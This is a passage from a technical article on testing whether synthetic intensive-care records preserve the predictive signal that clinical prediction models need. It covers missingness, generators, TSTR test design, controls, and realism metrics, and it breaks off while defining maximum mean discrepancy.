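# Testing whether synthetic intensive-care records preserve the signal that clinical prediction models need

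## Intensive-care records, synthetic copies and predictive signal

A synthetic intensive-care record is an artificial patient history that a computer model, the generator, produces after training on real patients' records. Researchers make such records mainly because real ones are hard to get. Hospitals are reluctant to share them because they worry about patient privacy. In *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications*, Li, Cairns and colleagues (2023) blame this for medical machine learning lagging behind other fields. A synthetic copy could in principle go to people who are not allowed to see the originals, and it could add patients to a dataset that has too few.

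Many people who use synthetic intensive-care records want to train or test a downstream model, meaning a clinical prediction model such as one that estimates a patient's chance of dying in the unit. The records must therefore preserve the relationships between variables that the model uses to make predictions. For example, patients with failing organs must die more often than patients without, by about as much as in the real records. A generator can reproduce the distribution of every column in the table and still miss this relationship.

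### One stay as data

An intensive-care unit (ICU) produces several kinds of data about each patient. Bedside monitors supply vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, usually at least once an hour. Laboratory results arrive irregularly, because a blood test happens only when someone orders it. Treatments such as ventilation, fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) start and stop during the stay. Age and sex stay fixed, and the stay ends with an outcome, such as death or discharge.

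*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) represents each stay as a matrix with one row per feature and one column per time step, plus a list of fixed attributes. Real records must first be converted to this format. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) did this by dividing each stay into five-minute steps, keeping the last value measured in each step, and carrying earlier values forward into empty steps.

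Kuo, Finfer and colleagues (2022) released synthetic intensive-care datasets with *Synthetic Acute Hypotension and Sepsis Datasets Based on MIMIC-III*. Their file for acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) holds 3,910 synthetic patients, each with 48 hourly rows of 20 clinical variables, or 960 entries per patient. Seven of the variables are flags for whether anyone measured a given quantity, such as urine output or lactate, in that hour.

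### Why a missing test can matter

Those flags exist because of informative missingness, which means that whether and when staff measured something is itself information about the patient. The standard example is lactate, a product of metabolism that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, among other causes. Doctors do not check it in everyone. *Serum lactate upon emergency department arrival* describes an emergency department where physicians tended to order the test when a patient looked seriously ill, for instance with worsening vital signs or reduced consciousness. The presence of a lactate value in the record therefore reflects a doctor's concern about the patient, whatever the result.

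Ba and Song (2026), in *Association of early lactate with 365-day all-cause mortality in critically ill patients*, compared patients who had a lactate test with those who did not. Of 2,001 intensive-care patients with a stroke diagnosis, 859 had a lactate result. Their median score on SOFA, a scale of organ failure on which higher is worse, was 7, against 3 for the untested patients, and about 86% were on a ventilator, against 27%. One-year mortality differed much less, at 33% against 29%, so in this group a lactate order was a far better sign of how sick a patient was at the time than of whether they would survive the year.

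The pattern of missing results across many tests predicts a good deal about survival. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, kept only a flag for whether each of 36 laboratory tests had a result. A logistic regression on these flags alone gave a patient who died within 30 days of leaving the unit a higher risk than one who did not about 68% of the time. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, most of them outside intensive care, and found that for 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

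A generator that outputs a plausible lactate value at every time step discards the pattern of missing measurements, which a downstream model could use. One remedy is to generate the gaps too. In *Reliable Generation of EHR Time Series via Diffusion Models*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) add a mask to each series that marks missing values with 1 and present values with 0, and their generator, TimeDiff, produces the mask as an additional series. *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) adapts TimeDiff to laboratory tests and reports that the synthetic data closely match real data in the joint pattern of values and gaps.

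The meaning of a gap varies, though. In cardiogenic shock, where the heart pumps too little blood, nearly every patient has lactate measured early, so the presence of an early result reveals little about the patient. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock* reports a measured lactate in 91% of six-hour windows just after admission and 62% by the end of the first day. Other gaps have nothing to do with the patient. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) warn in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that a unit in this multi-hospital database contributes no data of a given type if it lacks the right software interface, even if its staff took the measurements.

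### The public databases

Four databases recur throughout this research. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) document two generations of records from the same Boston hospital. eICU covers more of the United States, and *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the fourth database, which is Swiss.

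| Database | Source | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One hospital, Boston | 2001–2012 | Over 40,000 patients |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 ICU stays, 65,366 patients |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 stays, over 139,000 patients |
| HiRID | One hospital, Bern | 2008–2016 | Almost 34,000 admissions |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and cover some of the same years, so MIMIC-IV is not an independent check on a generator trained on MIMIC-III. HiRID has a reading every two minutes for most bedside measurements, compared with about one an hour in MIMIC-III. However, HiRID gives returning patients a new identifier, so nobody can tell when two admissions belong to the same person.

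All four require users to complete a course and sign a data use agreement, and HiRID's owners also review each proposed study. Similar restrictions apply to some synthetic data. The MIMIC maintainers ask people to treat any derived dataset or model as sensitive and share it under the original agreement, and access to the synthetic patients of Kuo and colleagues requires the same kind of credentials as access to the real ones.

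### What downstream models predict

Death is the most common prediction target. Yèche and colleagues predict death in the unit from the first 24 hours of the stay, and 8.3% of patients in their test set died. Models predict length of stay either as the number of hours remaining or as a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient will stay less than three days (*Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset*, 2024).

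Other tasks require predictions throughout the stay. The models of Yèche and colleagues estimate every five minutes whether a currently stable patient will go into respiratory or circulatory failure within 12 hours. Respiratory failure means a ratio of blood oxygen pressure to inhaled oxygen fraction below 300 mmHg. Circulatory failure means lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or any drug that supports the circulation. Because lactate helps define circulatory failure, a generator that distorts it damages the outcome label as well as the inputs.

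Models can also predict whether a patient will need a ventilator or a vasopressor. Li and colleagues' model uses 12 hours of measurements to predict whether such a treatment will start, stop, stay on or stay off in the next 12 hours.

### How generators work

In *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, Miletic and Sariyar (2025) reviewed 115 studies and found that neural networks dominate. Four families cover most of them.

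A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates records from random noise, and the other learns to distinguish them from real records. Training can be unstable, and some GANs undergo mode collapse, which means they stop generating records for certain kinds of patient.

A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from it. Decoding random lists then produces new records. Li and colleagues' EHR-M-GAN combines variational autoencoders with a GAN. The autoencoders convert continuous measurements and on/off treatments into a shared compressed form, and the GAN generates new data in that form.

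To train a diffusion model such as TimeDiff, designers add noise to real records in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse those steps. The network can then generate a new record by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step.

Autoregressive models generate a record one entry at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the entries before it. Language models do this with text, and the same architecture works on clinical events. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) takes the start of a patient's timeline as its prompt and extends it until reaching a time limit or an end marker.

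### Predictive signal

Let X stand for everything in the record at the moment of prediction, including which tests staff ran, and Y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given patient with a given outcome splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient of a given kind. Predictive signal is P(Y|X) for the kinds of patients who occur. The restriction matters because an error in P(Y|X) affects many predictions if that kind of patient is common, and none if no patient ever has that combination of measurements.

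Suppose that of 1,000 real patients, 200 have high lactate and 60 of those die, while 40 of the other 800 die. The risks are 30% and 5%. A generator could also produce 1,000 patients, with 200 having high lactate and 100 dying, but assign the deaths regardless of lactate, 20 to the high-lactate group and 80 to the rest. The proportion with high lactate and the death rate would both match the real data exactly, but a model trained on these records will learn no association between lactate and death.

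The way many generators are trained gives reason to expect failures of this kind. They learn by maximising the probability of whole records, and on a logarithmic scale the terms for the measurements X and the outcome Y add up: log P(X, Y) = log P(X) + log P(Y|X). With a death rate of 8.3%, a generator that got the rate right but ignored the measurements when deciding who dies would lose at most 0.41 bits per patient, the entire uncertainty in an event of that frequency. A layout like that of Kuo and colleagues has 960 other entries per patient that the generator must also model. The loss that Tian and colleagues minimise similarly adds the errors on the numerical series to the weighted errors on the discrete ones, with no separate term for the link between measurements and outcome.

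A large generator with plenty of data may learn the link between a patient's stay and its outcome even if training gives that link little weight. Designers can also make the generator use the outcome directly. One version of EHR-M-GAN is given a condition, such as death in the unit, and generates a stay to match. It learns P(X|Y), from which Bayes' rule recovers the signal: P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X). The recovered signal will still be too weak if the synthetic stays of patients who die are too similar to those of survivors.

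### Two scores for a prediction model

Researchers usually test whether synthetic records preserve the signal by training or running a downstream model and scoring its predictions. The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

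Suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest to lowest predicted risk of death, and the two who die are ranked first and fourth. Pairing each patient who died with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The first-ranked patient is above all eight survivors and the fourth-ranked patient is above six, so the model orders 14 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many false alarms come with each true one. A standard way to compute it is to go down the list, note at each death what share of the patients so far have died, and average those shares. Here the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which give an AUPRC of 0.75. Its level under random guessing is the outcome rate, here 0.2.

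AUROC and AUPRC diverge when outcomes are rare. If the example had ten times as many survivors, with 20 of the 80 ranked between the two deaths, AUROC would still be 0.875. But the second death would rank 22nd, so the share of deaths among patients ranked up to that point would fall to 2/22, and AUPRC would drop to about 0.55.

Real results show the same gap between AUROC and AUPRC. The mortality models that Yèche and colleagues compared all had an AUROC of about 0.90 and an AUPRC of about 0.60. Adding summaries of the patient's history to one of them, a boosted-tree model, raised its AUROC only from 0.888 to 0.905 but its AUPRC from 0.546 to 0.626. One summary was how often staff had measured each variable, so informative missingness may account for some of the gain. If a test of synthetic data reports only AUROC, readers could easily miss a loss of that size.

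Both scores depend only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every predicted risk would leave them unchanged, so calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, needs a separate check.

### What the records are for

How much signal a synthetic dataset needs depends on its use. Miletic and Sariyar distinguish several purposes, from simulating patients faithfully to building early software prototypes. For prediction models, four uses need different tests.

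Replacing real training data is the most demanding use of synthetic records. The downstream model trains only on synthetic patients and must then make predictions for real ones, so any distortion of P(Y|X) directly affects those predictions. Training on synthetic patients and testing on real ones (TSTR) imitates this use directly.

Using synthetic records to enlarge a real dataset is less demanding than using them to replace it, because the model still learns from the real patients. The relevant test compares a model trained on the real data alone with one trained on the real and synthetic data together. Synthetic data that fails as a replacement can still help here, for example by supplying more cases of a rare outcome.

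A synthetic test set is used to estimate how well an existing model would perform at a hospital whose data the model's developers cannot see. For the estimate to be useful, the model's score on the synthetic patients must be close to its score on the hospital's real patients. If the synthetic patients were too easy to classify, a mediocre model would look good.

Code development is the least demanding use of synthetic records. A programmer checking that a data pipeline runs needs records with the right columns, units, value ranges and gaps, but they don't need to contain any predictive signal.

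## Setting up a fair test: task, splits, controls and repeats

A test of synthetic records usually compares two scores. For records meant to replace real training data, the TSTR score (train on synthetic, test on real) comes from a downstream model trained on synthetic patients, and the TRTR score (train on real, test on real) comes from an identical model trained on real patients. Both models make predictions for the same real test patients. The TSTR gap is the TRTR score minus the TSTR score.

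A weaker link between measurements and outcome in the synthetic records widens the performance gap between models trained on synthetic and real data. A smaller training set or an unlucky random seed can also widen the gap, and overlap between training and test patients can hide it. The tester therefore has to settle most of the design before seeing any results.

### Fixing the task

The first decisions are the use, the cohort, the prediction time and the outcome. If the task is to predict death in the unit from the first 24 hours of data, the cohort must exclude patients who died or left within those 24 hours, because their stay ended before the prediction was due.

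The real test patients must also resemble the patients the model is meant for. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that adds synthetic records to a limited dataset and gets better results in internal cross-validation, meaning repeated tests on held-out parts of its own data. That improvement is no evidence that the model will work in a different population.

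Features must not include data from after the prediction time. *bioLeak* (2026), which introduces software for finding such errors, describes two forms. In look-ahead leakage, a predictor comes from the future, such as a later laboratory result. In target leakage, a predictor contains direct information about the outcome, such as a billing code or a drug given because of the diagnosis. A badly chosen prediction time has a similar effect. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death at the moment staff disconnect the ventilator, when the family has already decided to withdraw care, so the model detects a decision the doctors know about.

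Leakage can hide flaws in synthetic data. Suppose the features include a comfort-care-only order, which strongly predicts death. If the generator reproduces that relationship, a model trained on synthetic records can score nearly as well as one trained on real records, even if the generator has lost the effects of lactate and blood pressure.

### Splitting by patient

Many patients have more than one stay. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026), for example, uses hospital data covering 101,766 encounters with 71,518 people. If a tester assigns stays at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, a patient with two stays has a 32% chance of having one in each set. The downstream model could then score well by recognising that patient. The generator can also memorise the patient's training stay and reproduce it in the synthetic data, which helps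 the downstream model with the test stay.

Splitting the data by patient keeps one person's records from appearing in both the training and test sets. The readmission study put 57,214 people in training and 14,304 in testing, and kept each person's encounters together. HiRID can't be split this way because returning patients get new identifiers.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) state in *Model validation in machine learning* that the unit of the split must match whatever will be new when the model is used. They count 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. Repeating a split by the wrong unit makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure the performance being claimed. By the same rule, a claim that synthetic eICU records can train a model for a new hospital must be tested on hospitals whose records were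 not used to train the generator.

The data has to be split before any preprocessing step that computes values from it, such as filling gaps with an average or rescaling a variable by its mean and spread. If test patients contribute to those values, information about them enters the training. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) divided patients 64/16/20 into training, validation and test sets, computed the averages and scaling on the training set alone, and applied the same values to the other two. *SurvBench* (2025), a preprocessing pipeline for hospital records, always splits by patient and uses training-set averages, and users cannot switch off either rule.

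In a TSTR run, these numbers should come from the synthetic training set. Someone who receives only synthetic records has no real averages to use, so supplying them would make the test easier than the situation it imitates.

Testers should also save the prepared files instead of recreating them for each run. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic time series, reports that one prepared dataset had different values after two runs with the same settings and random seeds on different hardware.

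### Keeping test patients out of every choice

A fair test needs three separate groups of patients: one to train the generator, one to choose its settings, and one for the final test. Designers save copies of the generator, called checkpoints, as it trains over many passes through the data. Quality can rise and fall between checkpoints, so someone has to pick one. People most easily break the rule of separate groups at this step, by picking the checkpoint with the highest TSTR score on the test patients.

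Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true TSTR AUROC of 0.80, and their measured scores vary independently around that value by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.819 on average. If the TRTR score is 0.82 and only the best checkpoint is reported, the gap will appear to be about 0.001 when it is really 0.02. Checkpoints from one training run tend to score high or low together, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

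Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch guard against this in the original TSTR procedure (*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, 2017). They split the data first, train the generator on one part, and allow tuning on a classifier's performance only if a validation set is available. Baygin and colleagues similarly treat any data used to choose settings or decide when to stop training as development data.

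Validation patients' records can also help detect memorisation. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes tracking a generator's loss (its average error) on held-out records. If the loss keeps falling on training records but starts to rise on held-out ones, the generator is memorising. GANs lack an equivalent signal because their training losses do not reliably track output quality. Hyland and colleagues instead monitored a statistical distance between synthetic and validation records.

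It is safest to withhold the test patients' data until the model is final. The protocol of *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) allows no access to these data until training, early stopping, the choice of settings and calibration are complete.

A tester with records from 30,000 patients might use 11,000 to train the generator, 3,000 to choose settings and 5,000 for the final test, and keep the other 11,000 as a second real sample for the controls. Published splits vary. For example, *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) assigns 45% of patients to the generator, 45% to a holdout set and 10% to validation.

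### Controls

Controls are training sets for which the tester knows roughly what score to expect. The downstream model trains on each in turn and makes predictions for the same real test patients.

| Training data | Expected score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The real patients the generator trained on, as many as there are synthetic ones | The TRTR reference | Sets the standard |
| A second real sample of the same size | Close to TRTR | Measures the noise floor |
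| Real records with shuffled outcomes | AUROC near 0.5 on average | Finds errors in the test procedure |
| Records from a simple statistical generator | Between 0.5 and TRTR | Shows what a complex generator adds |
| An exact copy of the generator's training set | Equal to TRTR, apart from random starts | Finds errors in the handling of synthetic files |

Dataset size matters because a generator can produce any number of patients. If someone compares 50,000 synthetic patients with 11,000 real ones, the extra volume can mask a weaker signal in each synthetic record.

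The second real sample gives the noise floor, which is the difference in performance between models trained on two sets of real patients. If that difference is typically 0.004 in AUROC, real data would often fail a requirement that the TSTR gap be smaller than 0.004. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, include such a sample in GUIDE, their protocol for evaluating generators. They divide the real data into a set for the generator, a second training set and a test set. They also use the second set to judge how well synthetic records enlarge a dataset, by comparing the gain from adding them with the gain from adding as many real records.

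Shuffling the outcomes among real patients keeps every measurement and the death rate but destroys the predictive signal. Many shuffles are needed because a model trained on a single shuffle may happen to rank patients by how sick they are, or in the reverse order, and so score an AUROC far from 0.5. If the average AUROC over many shuffles is clearly above 0.5, real outcomes are still influencing the model, perhaps because the code keeps whichever training run has the best test score. Shuffling will not expose a leaked feature such as the comfort-care order, because it also breaks that feature's link to death.

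A simple statistical generator might assign each synthetic patient survival or death at the real death rate, then draw each measurement separately from its distribution among real patients with that outcome. Its records keep the link between each single measurement and death but lose combinations of measurements and trends over time. If a neural generator scores no higher than this one, its extra complexity brings no benefit for this task.

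An exact copy of the training set should match the TRTR score. If it scores lower, there is an error in how the files were handled, such as converting units twice. This control also shows that a generator can pass a TSTR test by copying patients.

Simionescu and Costa also damaged data by known amounts to see which scores changed. In one experiment on an artificial two-class task, they flipped a growing share of the outcome labels without changing the features. Under their default settings, the performance of a model trained on the damaged data fell steadily, with a rank correlation of 1.00 between the amount of damage and the drop in performance. A classifier trained to distinguish the damaged records from real ones performed about equally well throughout, with a correlation of 0.01, because it used only the features. A tester can repeat this experiment on intensive-care data to find out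 how much signal must be lost before the chosen test detects it.

### Three sources of variation

A repeated TSTR test gives a slightly different result each time because the generator produces a new sample of patients and the downstream model starts training from random values. The real test patients are also only a sample from a larger population.

If these sources act independently, and the tester averages over *m* synthetic datasets with *k* downstream models trained on each, the variance of the average gap is roughly

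σ²(synthetic sample) / *m* + σ²(random start) / *mk* + σ²(test patients)

where each σ is the standard deviation that one source causes by itself. (This assumes that the TRTR reference is an average over enough random starts to be stable.) Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.006, 0.004 and 0.007 in AUROC. A single run then has a standard deviation of 0.010. Five datasets with five models each bring it down to 0.0075, but no number of further runs can bring it below 0.007, because they all use the same test patients.

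Published studies vary widely in how many times they repeat an experiment. Isasa, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative assessment of synthetic time series generation approaches in healthcare*, drew eight synthetic datasets from each generator and averaged the results, while Ibrahim and colleagues used the five-by-five design, or 25 runs per condition. But when Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta (2023) reviewed 36 studies in *Methods for generating and evaluating synthetic longitudinal patient data*, they found that 69% generated a single synthetic dataset. (In their discussion, they put the share with more than one replication at only one in ten.) They warn that any result from one dataset could have arisen by chance, and suggest tens or hundreds of replicates.

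Whether that many are worthwhile depends on the other sources of variation. In the example above, going from five synthetic datasets to 100 would lower the standard deviation only from 0.0075 to 0.0070, so adding test patients would help more. Drawing more datasets from one trained generator also does not show how much retraining would change the generator. Supporting a claim about a generator's design, rather than about one dataset, requires several training runs.

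### An interval and a margin

Suppose that 400 of the 5,000 test patients died, and that the average TRTR score is 0.850 and the average TSTR score 0.838. The gap is 0.012. A bootstrap shows how much that figure depends on which patients happened to be in the test set:

1. Draw 5,000 patients from the test set at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
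2. Score the real-trained and synthetic-trained models on this same draw and subtract.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, sort the gaps, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The result might be a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.026. Step 2 uses the same draw for both kinds of model because a draw full of difficult patients lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of that effect. With 400 deaths, each score is uncertain by about 0.024 either way. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of about 0.034 either side of the gap, more than twice as wide as the one above. If patients have several stays, the draw must select patients and include all their stays.

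This interval treats the synthetic datasets as fixed. Including the variation between datasets and random starts would widen it slightly, to about 0.015 either side, based on the standard deviations given earlier.

The acceptance margin is the largest gap that the intended use can tolerate. Suppose the tester set it at 0.02 before the test. The synthetic data pass only if the whole interval lies below 0.02. The measured gap of 0.012 is well within the margin, but the interval extends to 0.026, so the data do not pass. The interval is not evidence that the two kinds of training data are equally good, because it includes 0.025 as well as zero. With four times as many test patients, the interval would be about half as wide, from 0.005 to 0.019, and the same gap would pass.

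The margin should be larger than the noise floor, and how much larger depends on the consequences of the model's errors. When the margin is chosen matters as much as its size, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the interval can pick one that the data meet.

In GUIDE, too, a score passes only if its lower bound reaches a preset threshold. Simionescu and Costa note that a failure can therefore mean either poor data or too little evidence, and that the bounds in their experiments are approximations. Their results also support fixing the downstream model in advance. In controlled experiments, the check on gains from added data failed in 50% of runs with a naive Bayes classifier and 48% with logistic regression, but in none with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

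### What published studies check

Two systematic reviews counted the kinds of evaluation used in studies of synthetic longitudinal health data. Their categories differ somewhat, and both cover more than intensive care.

| Evaluation | Miletic and Sariyar (115 studies) | Perkonoja and colleagues (36 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical resemblance | 96% | 92% |
| Performance of prediction models | 86% | 50% |
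| Agreement of statistical inferences, such as regression effects | 30% | 22% |
| Visual or other qualitative checks | 63% | Not a separate category |
| Clinical realism | 56% | Not a separate category |
| Privacy | 30% | 53% |

Miletic and Sariyar put the share of studies that check inferences at 30% in one place, but in another they count 29 studies, which would be 25%. Either way, both reviews found that studies check resemblance most often, and check predictions much more often than inferences. In the review by Perkonoja and colleagues, only about one in ten studies assessed resemblance, some form of utility and some form of privacy together.

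A study can include a prediction test and still make an unfair comparison. Of the 18 studies in that review that compared prediction models, two used a statistical test to check whether the difference in performance could be due to chance. Eleven publications described their evaluations too vaguely to rule out bias, often because they did not explain how the competing generators were trained. Seventeen publications carried a risk of selective reporting, mainly because they described analyses in their methods and then left out some or all of the results.

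### Why published scores are hard to compare

Scores from even careful studies may not be comparable. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, found this when they rebuilt four published generators in a single pipeline. Some of the old code depended on software libraries that had since changed. PromptEHR, for example, was incompatible with later versions of the evaluation library it used. Only HALO ran reliably with minimal changes.

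Other generators had changed as researchers rewrote them. The original MedGAN could generate either the presence of a diagnosis or the number of times it occurred. A later team that needed it only as a baseline rewrote it without the counts, and a later benchmark used that version. Scores reported for "MedGAN" in two papers could therefore come from programs with different abilities.

Studies also differed in the data they used. Many shorten diagnosis codes to three digits, which reduces 6,955 codes to 1,071 and merges uncomplicated diabetes with diabetes that has damaged the kidneys. This makes the generator's task easier and hides its failures on rare codes. When Jiang and colleagues used the full codes, every generator did much worse on the rarest ones. PromptEHR's original implementation also inserted half of a real patient's diagnosis codes into each synthetic record, so its published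 scores partly measured real data. Jiang and colleagues had the model generate every code instead.

Even when all the models were compared on the same data and metrics, their ranking depended on the metric. MedGAN matched the frequencies of individual diagnoses best, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), but a classifier could easily tell its records from real ones. MedGAN scored 0.06 on a scale where 0 means the classifier always succeeds and 1 means it can only guess. A small general-purpose language model, which Jiang and colleagues had added as a simple baseline, scored highest on that scale at 0.36, ahead of HALO at 0.33 and PromptEHR at 0.32. The comparison covers only diagnosis codes, so the ranking may not hold for vital signs or laboratory results.

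## Checking realism, and what those checks leave out

Fidelity, or realism, is how closely synthetic records match the statistical properties of real ones. Testers can check it before training any downstream model, starting with single variables and ending with whole records. Most fidelity checks leave out the outcome, so a dataset can pass them without containing any predictive signal.

Each fidelity score needs a noise floor. In *HyperNSDE*, Chassat and Guilloux (2026) obtained one by randomly splitting real data into halves and scoring one half as if it were synthetic. They worked with a cancer trial, a Parkinson's disease cohort and simulated patients, but the same procedure works for intensive care.

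### Single variables

The first check compares the distribution of each variable in the real and synthetic data. Histograms and frequency tables reveal impossible values, wrong units and missing categories. The Wasserstein distance, a common summary for numerical variables, is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If every synthetic heart rate were 3 beats per minute too high, the distance would be 3.

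To average over variables with different units, testers can divide each distance by the variable's range, but this makes the score sensitive to outliers. If heart rates run from 40 to 180, a distance of 3 gives a normalised score of 0.021. One erroneous synthetic value of 1,000 among many thousands would stretch the range to 960 and lower the score to 0.003, making the data look better. Checking the minimum and maximum first is safer.

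Checks that compare one variable at a time cannot detect lost relationships between variables. *FedEHR-Gen* (2026) states that its comparison of feature frequencies does not account for the order of events or dependencies between features. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) trained four generators on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults at risk of cardiovascular disease. All four broadly reproduced the overall distributions, but the frequencies of categories such as diabetes were less accurate within groups defined by social disadvantage. A risk model fitted to the diffusion generator's records also gave several risk factors much larger effects than they had in the original data.

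### Correlations between variables

The next check computes the correlation between every pair of variables in the real and synthetic datasets and summarises the differences, often as a root mean square. It can detect synthetic patients whose heart rate and blood pressure vary independently when they should move together. It misses relationships that are far from a straight line. If the risk of death rises at both very low and very high temperatures, the correlation between temperature and death can be close to zero. It can also miss effects that depend on a combination of three or more variables.

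A generator can match the correlations in the real data without learning which variables are directly related. All four generators in the cardiovascular study had a training term that penalised departures from the real correlation matrix. Kuo and colleagues ran an algorithm that infers direct links between variables on both the synthetic and the original data. For three of the generators, typically only 29% to 41% of the links found in the synthetic data were also found in the original data.

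Measurement times affect the score too. MultiNODEs, one of the generators that Chassat and Guilloux compared, produces values at regular intervals. On simulated patients, its correlation error was 0.084, which looked better than the 0.118 of their own generator, HyperNSDE. When they evaluated both generators at the original patients' irregular measurement times, MultiNODEs' error rose to 0.494, while HyperNSDE's barely changed, at 0.115. The noise floor was 0.061.

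### Change over time

A synthetic dataset can have the right distribution at every hour and still contain patients whose measurements jump about at random. In *Evaluation metrics for temporal preservation in synthetic longitudinal patient data* (2026), Perkonoja, Movahedi and colleagues proposed ten metrics to detect problems like this. The metrics cover four aspects: averages and quantiles over time, variance and autocorrelation (how strongly a patient's earlier values relate to later ones), individual trajectories, and measurement times. Because patients are measured at different times, most of the metrics use kernel smoothing, which estimates the value at a given hour from nearby measurements, giving the closest ones the most weight.

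Their main tool for autocorrelation is the variogram. For a time lag *u*, it is

γ(*u*) = ½ × average of [*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* + *u*)]²

where *r* is the amount by which a patient's value differs from the average at that time, and the average runs over pairs of measurements from the same patient. Suppose that body weight in a unit has a standard deviation of 20 kg, and so a variance of 400. A patient's weight hardly changes in two days, so the variogram should be close to zero. If a generator drew each of a patient's weights independently, the variogram would be about 400, even though the distribution at every hour would be perfect.

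Perkonoja and colleagues found this type of failure in practice. They trained two generators on MIMIC-III: HALO, which uses a language-model architecture, on 32,060 patients, and Health Gym GAN on 3,910 patients with acute hypotension. HALO's synthetic weights had nearly the right mean, quantiles and total variance. But their variogram was far too high, and plots of individual patients showed weights fluctuating like random noise from one measurement to the next.

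HALO's respiratory rates kept patients in roughly the right order over time but varied far too much. This happened because HALO sorts values into bins and draws uniformly within each bin, and one very wide bin produced extreme values. Health Gym GAN produced too few high values of aspartate aminotransferase, a liver enzyme recorded at only 1.5% of time points in the real data. It also missed the falling trend in many of the patients who started with the highest levels. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, Health Gym GAN reproduced changes from the most common level reasonably well but not changes from rare levels.

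These results come from one trained copy of each generator, and the study did not measure how well the synthetic data trained a prediction model. The metrics also treat each variable separately, so lactate could score well on all of them even if the synthetic patients who died no longer had rising lactate. According to the study, testers can compute every metric within subgroups. Doing so for survivors and non-survivors would expose this problem.

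### Timing and frequency of measurements

Because of informative missingness, the schedule of tests needs its own check. Perkonoja and colleagues use three metrics for it:

- Measurement density is the share of a variable's measurements that fall at each time point.
- Measurement similarity pairs each synthetic patient with a real one so that their schedules match as closely as possible overall, and then gives the share of time points on which the pairs agree about whether a measurement exists.
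- Dropout divergence compares the distributions of the time after which a patient has no more measurements.

For systolic blood pressure from HALO, similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.95 between two real samples, and dropout divergence was 0.31, compared with 0.03. Also, only 13.1% of HALO's synthetic measurements fell exactly on the hour, compared with 99.7% in its training data.

Similarity scores are not very informative for rare tests. If a test appears at 1.5% of time points in both datasets, the real and synthetic schedules could have no measurements in common and still agree on 97% of time points. Health Gym GAN's score of 0.98 for the liver enzyme is therefore weak evidence, although the score between real samples was only slightly higher, at 0.99.

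None of the three metrics shows whether the right patients have the measurements. A generator could give the test schedules of the sickest patients to the healthiest ones and still get a perfect score on all three, because the metrics depend only on the schedules. To detect this, a tester has to compare measured and unmeasured patients, for example on organ-failure scores or death rates.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

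Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It relies on a kernel *k*, a function that gives the similarity of two records. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = average *k*(real, real′) + average *k*(synthetic, synthetic′) − 2 × average *k*(real, synthetic)

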